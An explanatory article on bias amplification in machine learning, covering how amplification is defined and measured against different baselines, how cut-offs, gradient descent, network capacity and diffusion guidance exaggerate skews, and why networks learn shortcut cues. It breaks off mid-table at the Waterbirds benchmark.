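# Bias amplification and over-reliance on heuristics in AI decisions

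## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

Bias amplification occurs when an AI system's outputs are more skewed than a stated baseline, such as its training data, the judgement of people doing the same task, or an earlier version of the system. Researchers have reported it in image labelling, image generation, exam scoring and the prediction of reoffending. A system trained on human data can therefore be more biased than the society that produced the data, although people often assume it will be at most equally biased.

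The best-known early example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs that annotators had labeled with the activity and the person performing it. In the training photographs of cooking, the cook was a man in 33% and a woman in the rest. On new photographs, the trained model labeled the cook as a man in only 16%. The paper's abstract reports this as a growing gap between women and men, from just over 33 percentage points in the training set to 68 in the model's predictions.

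The skew also grew for other activities. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% in the training set to 12% in the predictions, and their share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Averaged over 212 activities, the existing skew grew by 5.0 percentage points. For 66 kinds of object in COCO, a second image collection, it grew by 3.6 points. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already accounted for more than 70% of the photographs. Only 46% of the 212 activities showed any amplification, so the overall average reflects large shifts in those activities. The models are long out of date, but later researchers still start from the definition and measure that Zhao and colleagues proposed.

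### Terms

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature, and a system can be biased in one sense but not another. A social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that psychologists first described in humans, such as giving a different answer when only the wording of the question changes. A statistical bias is the difference between a procedure's average result and the true value. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a statistical bias but no social bias.

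A payroll file that correctly records unequal pay has no statistical bias, yet a model that learns from it will learn the inequality. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, similarly distinguish bias in how people build a model, bias from a sample that misrepresents the population, and social bias, which can be present even when the sample is perfectly representative. Collecting more data may make a sample more representative, but it doesn't remove discrimination that the data record accurately.

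A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives the right answer but fails in predictable cases. A good example is "If someone is cooking, the thing in their hand is probably a spatula." A shortcut is a heuristic that a model learned from data and that relies on an easy cue instead of the property that matters. For example, a model might label a person a woman because there is a kitchen in the background.

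A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership without naming it, as writing style can. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied the automated scoring of science tests in California and compared answers by English language learners with answers by other students who had received the same score. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart, with an area under the curve of 0.79 to 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A scoring model could therefore treat language learners differently even without a field that identifies them.

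A base rate is the share of cases in a population or group that have a given label. If 71% of the people in an image collection are men, the base rate of men is 71%, and anyone who claims that some object is associated with men has to take that rate into account.

### Selection rate and impact ratio

For decisions about people, the usual summary is the selection rate, which is the share of a group that the system selects. If a firm interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A common rule of thumb, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trace to American guidelines on employee selection from 1978, treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, so this firm would fail the test.

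Ratios and differences can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a disparity has grown. If an old procedure selects 10% of men and 5% of women, and a new one selects 40% and 30%, the impact ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.75 while the gap doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the interview example, rejection rates are 0.50 for men and 0.70 for women, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.71 instead of 0.60. A claim of amplification therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure and outcome were used.

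### Three baselines

The most direct baseline is the training data, because a comparison with it isolates what the learning process added, but the result can depend on which part of the data is compared. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with the captioned images in its training set. Only 10% of the engineers it generated were women, compared with 25% of the engineers in the training images. However, the study's prompts ("a photo of the face of an engineer") never mentioned gender, while training captions often did, especially when the person's gender was unexpected for the job: 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among training images whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% of the engineers were women,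 the same share as in the generated images.

Across 62 occupations, amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points when measured against all matching training images. It fell to 8.66 points when Seshadri and colleagues dropped captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.35 when they also kept only the captions closest in wording to the prompts. About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the training captions and the prompts. However, a user who types a bare prompt still gets the 10%.

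Human judgement is the natural baseline when people supplied the labels or would otherwise make the decision. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this baseline to test preference models, which learn to predict which of two answers a human rater would choose. The study altered answers to isolate one feature at a time, then compared how strongly that feature correlated with the raters' choices and with the model's. A stronger correlation with the model's choices is a sign of over-reliance. The human baseline also varied, since the same feature could correlate differently with raters' choices in the altered answers than in ordinary training examples. This may be because people notice a feature more when it stands alone.

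The remaining baseline is an earlier round or model, such as last year's version, the same model before a training stage, or the system before it began to learn from its own decisions. Comparing against it shows whether bias has grown, but not how large it is. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. In images from the newest, SD 3 Medium, the share of women was 20.4 percentage points lower than in American labour statistics. For its predecessor, SDXL, the gap was 31.2 points. Bias therefore fell between the two models, though SD 3 Medium still substantially underrepresents women relative to the workforce.

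Labour statistics are separate from all three baselines. They are a popular comparison because they are public, while many developers do not publish their training data. A gap between a model's output and the workforce cannot show where the skew entered, since the training data may already have had it. Such studies also disagree on the direction of the skew. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that when language models invented workers in 41 occupations, they put too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), image generators exaggerated men's share of male-typed jobs but roughly matched the labour data for female-typed ones.

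Gupta and Brown count any shortfall of women as amplification, so their figures need careful reading. In the United States, 82% of social workers are female, compared with 22% of those in SD 2.1's images. This 60-point shift reverses the real skew rather than exaggerating it. The distance from an even split shrank slightly, from 32 points to 28. Seshadri and colleagues exclude such reversals from their average.

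Tests of a single language model can lead to three different conclusions about its bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They asked four successive versions to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without giving the worker's gender.

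- Compared with the version before fine-tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of further training and 3.14 times as high after the last.
- Compared with labour statistics, the stories had too many women in all but the most male-dominated occupations.
- In the fine-tuning data, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, and female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% overall, too little to explain the shift.

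Calling all of this amplification would be a stretch, because when a mostly male occupation becomes mostly female in the stories, the model has replaced one skew with the opposite one.

The cleanest demonstration comes from Wang and Russakovsky (2021), who scored the same outputs against four different baselines in *Directional Bias Amplification*. They had a program built on BERT, an early language model, fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "[blank] is a new carpenter". A positive score means the pronouns leaned further in the expected direction than the baseline did.

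| Baseline | Amplification in the choice of pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| Counts in English Wikipedia, part of BERT's training data | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

Measured against the labour statistics, the model seems to reduce bias on average. But it favoured "he" overall, which worsened the skew for some occupations and reduced it for others, and the average doesn't show these differences. The right baseline depends on the use. For instance, a tool that writes example sentences for schoolbooks has little reason to match the gender ratios of the 2016 workforce.

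### Zhao's measure and its faults

Zhao and colleagues defined a bias score for an activity and a group as the number of images that show the activity with that group, divided by the number that show it with any group. The score for women and cooking was 0.66 in the training data and 0.84 in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. To get one figure for a whole model, they took only the pairs in which the group's training score was above an even share (one half, with two groups), added up the changes in score, and divided by the number of activities.

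The measure needs only the training counts and the model's predictions, not correct labels for the new images. This is convenient, but Wang and Russakovsky showed that it has drawbacks.

This measure covers only the group overrepresented in an activity. If 40 of the 50 people in group A have a label and 10 of the 50 in group B have it, a model that wrongly removes the label from all ten in B scores 40/40 − 40/50 = 0.20. A model that wrongly adds it to the ten in A who lack it scores 50/60 − 40/50 = 0.033. Both models make ten errors in the direction of the stereotype, but the first scores six times as high as the second.

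The measure also doesn't account for base rates. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women. Men make up 56% of the people in images with ovens, so the measure counts ovens as associated with men. But 56% is well below men's share of the whole collection, which means that women are overrepresented in images with ovens. The model exaggerated that link by predicting too few men near ovens, yet the measure gave a score of −0.10, which indicates a reduction in bias.

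The measure also doesn't separate two different mistakes. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been predicting keyboards too often in images of men, or men too often in images with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked both and found that the error was in the model's gender predictions. The model predicted keyboards in images of men less often than they occurred (0.20% against 0.32%), but when a keyboard was present, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time, against a true 70%. Fixing the object detector would therefore not have helped.

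### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement has two separate scores. The first measures how the group affects the predicted task, such as whether being a woman makes the model more likely to predict "cooking". It takes the true group as given and compares the predicted and true rates of the task. The second measures how the task affects the predicted group, such as whether cooking makes the model more likely to predict "woman". It takes the true task as given and compares the predicted and true shares of the group.

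The first score starts with the predicted rate of each task in each group and subtracts the true rate. The sign of the difference is reversed if the group and task occur together in the training data less often than their separate base rates would imply, so a positive number always means that an existing association became stronger. The score is the average of these numbers over all groups and tasks.

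For example, in a dataset of 100 women and 100 men, annotators label 60 women and 40 men as cooking, and a model predicts cooking for 70 women and 30 men. Women labelled as cooking make up 0.30 of the dataset, more than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected if cooking were independent of gender, so cooking is positively correlated with being a woman and negatively correlated with being a man. The women's rate rises from 0.60 to 0.70, a change of +0.10. The men's rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30, a change of −0.10, which counts as +0.10 after the sign reversal. The average of the two is 0.10.

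The annotators and the model both label 100 people as cooking, so checking the overall rate would not reveal the amplification. Comparing impact ratios would reveal it, because the ratio drops from 40/60 = 0.67 in the annotations to 30/70 = 0.43 in the model's predictions.

The score depends on the formula. Wang and colleagues, in their work on exam scoring, subtract the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. Here that gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, twice the directional score for the same model. Amplification figures from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which formula each paper uses.

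Measuring the two directions separately makes it possible to see where amplification occurs. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO images, partly and then completely, and trained models to predict both objects and gender. Zhao's measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019 as more of the people was covered. The effect of gender on the predicted objects fell from about zero to slightly below it, as one would hope, but the effect of objects on the predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had only the objects left to use. A developer can remove the effect on predicted gender entirely by not predicting gender, and few applications need to predict it.

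These measures have several limits. Scores can vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy barely changes, and Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 fairness papers gave no margin of error. The measure also covers only one label at a time. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2023) points out that in imSitu "pouring" and "indoors" each skew male, but the two together skew female. The measure also misses cues that nobody annotated. A dataset may balance women and men for cooking, for example, but still show aprons mostly on women. Free text needs different measures. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner argue that measures built for fixed labels cannot capture the meaning of an image caption, and that an earlier measure made for captions could not identify the source of the amplification.

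### Accuracy and the status quo

In the cooking example, the model must have wrongly labeled at least ten women as cooks and missed at least ten men who were cooking. Wang and colleagues give the general form, in which a group's predicted rate minus its true rate equals its false positives minus its false negatives, each as a share of the group. Amplification, measured as a difference between gaps, therefore comes entirely from errors that fall unevenly between groups. In exam scoring, it grows when the model wrongly awards high scores to native speakers more often than to language learners, or wrongly denies them to learners more often than to native speakers.

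A perfectly accurate classifier therefore amplifies nothing, provided that the new cases resemble the training data. Reducing amplification need not conflict with accuracy, whereas requiring equal selection rates does whenever the true rates differ between groups. Amplification can also be easy to reduce. Zhao's COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off until the predicted share matched the true one, and amplification by Zhao's measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The constraint that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

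The argument about errors applies only where a correct answer exists. No pronoun is correct for an unnamed carpenter, for example, so amplification in text and image generation is measured as the distance between the distribution of the model's outputs and a reference distribution that someone has to choose.

Zero amplification does not imply accuracy, either. Suppose the model makes no mistakes about men but is wrong about 40 of the 100 women, labeling 20 as cooking who are not and missing 20 who are. The predicted cooking rate for women is still 60%, so amplification is zero.

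The larger objection is that the baseline itself may be biased. According to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), removing amplification reduces bias only to the level already in the training set. If the data record an injustice, a model with no amplification still reproduces it. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but at every realistic cut-off, the rate at which it wrongly classed people as high-risk differed widely between the two racial groups they compared. The training labels in this field also typically come from arrest records, which reflect whom the police arrest as well as who offends.

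Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used COMPAS data too, and they did find amplification. They trained a standard statistical classifier on the scores that COMPAS had assigned, counting scores of six to ten as high-risk. They report that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk in the COMPAS scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the new model's predictions. The two findings are compatible because Wang and Russakovsky compared COMPAS with records of reoffending, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared a model trained on COMPAS scores with COMPAS itself. Their result is good evidence that a model can exaggerate the skew in the scores it learns from, but weaker evidence about COMPAS, whose exact model is a trade secret.

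## How training and cut-offs exaggerate a pattern in the data

A model can exaggerate a skew even when its training data are accurate and its code has no mistakes. This often happens at the last step, when a program turns a probability into a yes or a no. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (2024), a program predicts which applicants will succeed from their gender alone. Of every 100 women, 49 would succeed, compared with 51 of every 100 men. The program could accurately estimate a 49% chance for each woman and 51% for each man, but with a cut-off at 50%, it rejects all the women and accepts all the men. The gap between women and men grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

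No other rule makes fewer errors than this cut-off. When equal numbers of women and men apply, it decides correctly for 51% of applicants, compared with 50% if everyone were accepted, but it rejects all the women.

### Cut-offs when the features reveal little

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out the size of this effect for a textbook problem. Each case has one of two labels. Each feature follows a bell curve that has the same spread for both labels but may have a different mean, and the features are independent of one another once the label is fixed. Leino and colleagues then took the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors that these features allow. Their baseline is the true share of the commoner label, p, and the amplification B is how far the predicted share exceeds it:

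B = 1 − p − (1 − p) · Φ(β + D/2) − p · Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

D is the distance between the means of the two labels, in standard deviations. With several features, D is the Mahalanobis distance, which combines them into one number. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that 75% of cases have the common label, and that a feature with a standard deviation of 1 averages 0 in the rare cases and 0.5 in the common ones. A low value is evidence for the rare label. But the common label is three times as likely to begin with, so the rare label is the better guess only when the value is more than three times as likely in a rare case as in a common one. That happens only when the feature is below −1.95, which is true of 2.6% of the rare cases and 0.7% of the common ones.

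In the formula, β is −2.197 and B is 0.238. The classifier predicts the common label in 98.8% of cases, although only 75% have it. Out of 1,000 cases, 250 have the rare label, but the classifier predicts it for only about 12, and about half of those predictions are correct. Its accuracy is 75.1%, barely better than the 75% from always guessing the common label.

Better features shrink the effect quickly. The formula gives these results for the same base rate of 75%:

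| Distance between the means (standard deviations) | Cases given the common label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 87.3% |

If both labels are equally common, neither starts with an advantage, so the amplification is zero however far apart the means are. Real data roughly follow the same pattern. In a dataset on drug consumption, where the base rate was 78% and the means were 0.86 apart, a simple classifier predicted the common label 12 percentage points too often. In a breast cancer dataset, where the base rate was 63% and the means were 1.81 apart, the excess was 2 points.

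A developer can't remove this kind of amplification without losing accuracy. In the example with half a standard deviation, moving the cut-off until the classifier predicts the common label in exactly 75% of cases would lower its accuracy from 75.1% to about 68.8%. Better features would reduce both the errors and the amplification, but they may not exist.

The argument also works without bell curves. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) covers any calibrated classifier, meaning one whose probabilities are right on average: of the cases it scores at 70%, 70% have the label. Such scores add up to the correct totals, so the amplification comes from replacing each score with the most likely label. The amplification can't exceed the average error of the scores. There is none when the scores are perfect, but when the features are useless, every case gets the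 most common label. Someone who only needs to know how many of 1,000 borrowers will repay can therefore avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities instead of applying a cut-off.

Leino's formula concerns labels, not groups of people. If 75% of men and 75% of women repay their loans, and the features are equally weak predictors for both, a lender that uses the classifier approves 98.8% of each group, so there is no gap. A gap appears when one group has the label more often, as with the applicants above. It can also appear when the features are less informative about one group. Suppose repayment rates are equal, but the features separate good from bad borrowers by two standard deviations among men and by half a standard deviation among women. If the lender uses the most accurate cut-off for each group, it approves 78.6% of the men and 98.8% of the women.

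### Too much weight on weak features

According to the formula, no skew should appear when the two labels are equally common, but trained models do show one. Leino and colleagues traced it to stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a few training examples at a time.

Researchers generated data in which each label had exactly half of the cases. Each label had one strong feature pointing to it, while many weak features all pointed to the same label. A feature is weak if its values for the two labels overlap heavily, so the best classifier gives it little weight. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. When examples were scarce, gradient descent gave the weak features more weight than the best classifier does. The excess weight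 on each feature was small, but because the weak features all favored the same label, together they pushed many cases with the other label across the cut-off.

With 1,000 weak features, the model predicted the favoured label in about 74% of cases instead of 50%, and its accuracy was 74.9%. A lack of information can't be the cause, because the features together separate the two labels almost perfectly. The skew shrank as the number of training examples rose from 100 to 1,000. It also depended on the training method. Support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, showed the same skew when trained with gradient descent but little of it when trained with a different procedure.

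The evidence from real data is more mixed. In a prostate dataset with a base rate of 51%, the trained model predicted the more common label in about 98% of cases. However, only 44% of the features pointed towards that label, so the number of features on each side doesn't explain the result. The weight given to each feature must matter too. A neural network that labelled photographs of faces as attractive or not provides better support. Its predictions were 7.7 percentage points above the base rate of 50.4%. When Leino and colleagues removed the less influential features from its last layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

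This kind of amplification is therefore avoidable, unlike the kind that comes from the cut-off. A developer who sees only that a model predicts "yes" too often can't tell which kind is the cause. In Leino's setting, the developer can use the base rate to rule out the cut-off only if that rate is exactly one half. With very weak features, even a base rate of 51% can lead the Bayes-optimal classifier to predict the common label almost every time.

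### Learning the majority first

Gradient descent can also take a long time to reduce a model's errors on a small group. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, into L = L₁ + L₀. L₁ is the sum of the majority's errors divided by n, the total number of training examples, and L₀ is the sum of the minority's errors divided by n. If the minority makes up 3% of the examples and errors are equally large in both groups, L₀ is only 3% of the total and has a similarly small effect on each change to the weights.

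For nearly every setting of the weights, a step that reduces L also reduces L₁. The exceptions are close to the points where L₁ levels off. Training can therefore first reach what Bachoc and colleagues call a stereotypical predictor, a model that fits the majority and ignores the minority. They prove that under strong imbalance, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one counterpart nearby that accounts for all the data.

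A model with a single weight, x, shows why the last stretch is slow. Let the majority's loss be L₁ = x²/2 and the minority's be L₀ = 0.01 · (x − 1)²/2. The best weight is 0 for the majority, 1 for the minority, and about 0.0099 for the total loss. Gradient descent starting from −2 moves quickly at first, because the slope of the total loss there is about −2. When it reaches 0, it has covered more than 99% of the distance, but the slope is now −0.01 and each further step is tiny. In a model with millions of weights, this last stretch can be a small part of the total distance and still determine how the model treats the minority.

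Bachoc and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on a two-class problem in which about 3% of the images belonged to the minority. They trained the network first on the majority alone, then on all the data. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the training data, to get from the stereotypical predictor to its counterpart. The weights changed by only 0.6% of their overall size.

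The 469 epochs aren't typical, because that starting point was deliberately chosen to be unlucky. From random starting weights, the network classified 99% of all training images correctly after about 100 epochs and 99% of the minority images after about 140, compared with 600 from the unlucky start. The usual delay in this test was closer to 40% than to several hundred percent. But a developer could easily miss this delay, because with a 3% minority, a network can be right on 99% of all images and still be wrong on a third of the minority ones.

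Other tests produced longer delays. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 5,000 images to 50. They measured how much longer that class took to reach 90% accuracy than the collection as a whole. The delay ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest, and there was no delay when the class kept 4,000 images. The delay also depends on more than the size of the minority. It was 416% in census data where women with high incomes made up 3% of the training set, but 45% in satellite images with a minority of about the same size.

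These tests use the model's own overall progress as the baseline, not the share of each label in the data. The figures also come mainly from the training examples, so they show when a network has fitted the minority, but it may still do poorly on new cases. An easy cue can make the early phase worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theory in which a strong enough cue lowers the error on majority examples at the start of training and raises it on the minority examples for which the cue is wrong.

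### Controlled tests

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough experiments, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took collections of small images, randomly labelled half of the original classes "positive" and the other half "negative", and trained networks to tell the two apart. To create groups, they inverted the colours of some images. Inverting 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, for example, makes inversion a good but imperfect clue to the label. They scored the networks with Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure, using the true label rates in each group as the baseline.

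The networks amplified no bias when the groups had no link to the labels. They consistently exaggerated a partial link, generally by more as the link grew stronger. They could not exaggerate a complete link, where inversion fully predicted the label. On CIFAR-100, the harder of the image collections, networks even weakened a complete link slightly, probably because they couldn't always tell whether an image was inverted.

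Hall and colleagues varied their networks' capacity, meaning how complex a pattern a network can learn, by changing the depth (from 8 to 110 layers), the width, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell as capacity grew, and then rose again. Their explanation is that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and Akhtar, 2025) reports a similar effect of depth in image generators. From the same random starting points, deeper models tended to produce the majority class where shallower ones had produced the minority.

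Accuracy, unlike amplification, kept rising with depth and width. It was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore end up with more amplification than necessary. Although amplification consists of errors, a model can make fewer errors in total while more of them fall in the direction of the existing skew.

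Overconfidence was a poor predictor of amplification. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. As overconfidence rose, amplification rose among the larger networks but fell among the smaller ones.

Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, as one would expect from Leino's work on weak features. But amplification was also low when the training set was very small. Hall and colleagues suspect that these networks mostly learned chance details of their few examples and missed the link between group and label, so they had nothing to amplify. A low amplification score is no reason to trust such a network, which is also the least accurate.

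Amplification also varied greatly during training. It was highest near the beginning, when the networks were already accurate on images whose label matched the usual group but very inaccurate on the others. It then declined over most of the 500 epochs, with small increases whenever the training step size dropped. Imbalance alone doesn't explain the high early amplification, although it resembles the majority-first pattern. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that networks predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training weakened the link between group and label.

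Hall and colleagues tested this directly by blending two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varying how visible each was. Networks weakened the bias when the group was hard to see, and amplified it only once the group photograph was more visible than the class photograph. All of these results come from yes-or-no tasks with two artificial groups, and the researchers say the findings may not carry over to language models or recommendation systems.

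These results complicate the advice from Bachoc and colleagues, who recommend larger networks and longer training for imbalanced data. Both help a network fit a small minority, but Hall's networks amplified bias more beyond a certain size, and their amplification crept up again in the last stage of training. *Position* (2026) argues for more research on training dynamics. It describes work on fairness as trial and error, since no theory yet predicts how changing the training data will alter the finished model's bias.

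### Balanced groups

A model can treat two groups unequally even when the data contains equal numbers of each and no misleading cue. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, show this mathematically for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and for a version of it that imitates a simple neural network. As an unusual baseline, they train a separate model for each group and measure the gap between the two models' errors on new cases. Then they train one model on both groups together and measure the gap between its errors on each. They divide the second gap by the first, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For example, if the separate models' errors differ by 0.1 and the joint model's errors differ by 0.3, the ratio is 3.

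In the main example, each group supplies half of the data, but the features vary more in one group than in the other and predict the outcome differently. A model trained on both groups together must use one set of weights. Under some conditions, the ratio rises well above 1. If there are more features than training examples, the ratio peaks when the model has about as many parameters as examples and stays above 1 in larger models. If the numbers of features and examples are similar, making the model very large can greatly increase the ratio. Simulations closely matched these predictions.

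Training time also affects the ratio. Early in training it is close to 1, because neither the joint model nor the separate ones have learned much. With more training, it generally rises in models with more parameters than examples and falls in models with fewer. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training, but they compared predictions with true label rates, so the two results don't conflict.

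Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. They gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. A separate model for the green digits did much worse than one for the red digits, but a joint model performed about equally well on both because it could apply what it learned from the more accurate red labels to the green digits. Whether a joint model helps the worse-off group therefore depends partly on how similar the groups' patterns are. The theory assumes linear models and roughly bell-shaped data, so it is better evidence that balanced data can be insufficient than it is of how large the effect would be in a modern system.

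### Sampler settings in image generators

In image generators, bias can change after training. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. The program that runs these steps, called the sampler, usually compares the network's prediction given the user's prompt with its prediction given an empty prompt, then moves the image further in the direction of the difference. The guidance scale sets how far the image moves.

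*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2026) found that changing only the sampler's settings could make the same trained network reduce or amplify the bias in its data. Some of the networks had learned from digits on coloured backgrounds, others from faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The generated images followed the usual pairing less often than the training images did when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong.

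A simplified calculation shows how guidance exaggerates a pattern. Suppose the prompt "engineer" gives 30% women without guidance, an empty prompt gives 50%, and only the person's gender affects how well an image fits the prompt. The odds of a woman are then 3 to 7 with the prompt and 1 to 1 without it. Doubling the strength of the prompt squares the ratio between these odds, which lowers the share of women to 16%. Tripling it cubes the ratio, which lowers the share to 7%.

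Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separated the model's own bias from the bias that guidance adds. They trained a network on red and green digits, in which the share of red ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the generated shares were within about 2 points of the training data, and the gap widened as guidance increased. They also steered one network with two classifiers, one trained on the original data and the other on data with the colours reversed. The network amplified bias in opposite directions depending on the classifier, which is strong evidence that guidance caused the amplification.

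Guidance may also explain why some image generators exaggerate men's share of male-typed jobs more than women's share of female-typed ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four wordings of the prompt. In FLUX.2, a recent generator, more guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of cases where it was male, but in only 40% where it was female. The difference was much smaller in SD 3 (75% against 71%). In both models, the empty prompt appears to lean towards women, so guidance pushes away from women unless the job prompt leans towards them more strongly. In the simplified calculation, if the empty prompt gives 60% women and a job prompt gives 55%, doubling the prompt's strength lowers the share to 50%. When Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt towards men, the difference between male-typed and female-typed jobs shrank in both models.

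Besides guidance, the number of denoising steps also affects bias. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. They had no matching figure for the training data, so this shows that the bias changes but not that it exceeds the bias in the data. They suspect that taking few steps introduces small numerical errors, which divert some images from the most common path. A score for image quality stopped improving after relatively few steps, while the share of men continued to rise.

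## Why models rely on easy cues

When Hall and colleagues blended two photographs, networks amplified bias only when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Ease matters because several features often predict the same label, and training tends to favour the one a network learns fastest. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can recognise most cows by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that such a shortcut works on new cases that resemble the training data and fails only when conditions change.

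"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern but could only guess on images that didn't, because it had learned position instead of shape. Sorting by position and sorting by shape both fit the training images perfectly, so nothing in the data could show which rule the network's designers wanted.

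### How a shortcut forms

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why a network that has learned one good cue often fails to learn another. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each training example pushes on the weights in proportion to its remaining error. The push is 0.5 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 50%, as it might at the start of training, and 0.01 when that probability reaches 99%.

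Suppose that grass and the animal's shape both predict "cow", and the network learns grass first. Once grass alone lets it give the correct label a 99% probability on most images, those images push it towards learning the shape only a fiftieth as strongly as they did at first. Images in which grass gives the wrong answer still push hard, but there may be very few of them. Training longer doesn't necessarily help. In a test with two groups of points on a plane, a network that could separate them by horizontal position alone ignored vertical position, even after longer training and several standard changes to the training method.

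Which cue a network uses first depends largely on how simple the cue is. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels. They made images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half the networks used, they shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the vehicles left the networks' score at a perfect 1.0, while shuffling the digits reduced it to 0.5, the same as guessing.

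In experiments with artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it classified only 95% of cases correctly and more complex features could classify all of them. This preference is less extreme in networks trained on ordinary photographs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes research in which networks learned simpler features earlier and gave them more weight, but still used complex ones. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work that recovered the intended features by retraining only a network's last layer, so a network may have learned the harder cue but given it too little weight.

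### Birds and backgrounds

The best-known benchmark for shortcuts is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) gives the sizes of the four groups:

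| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
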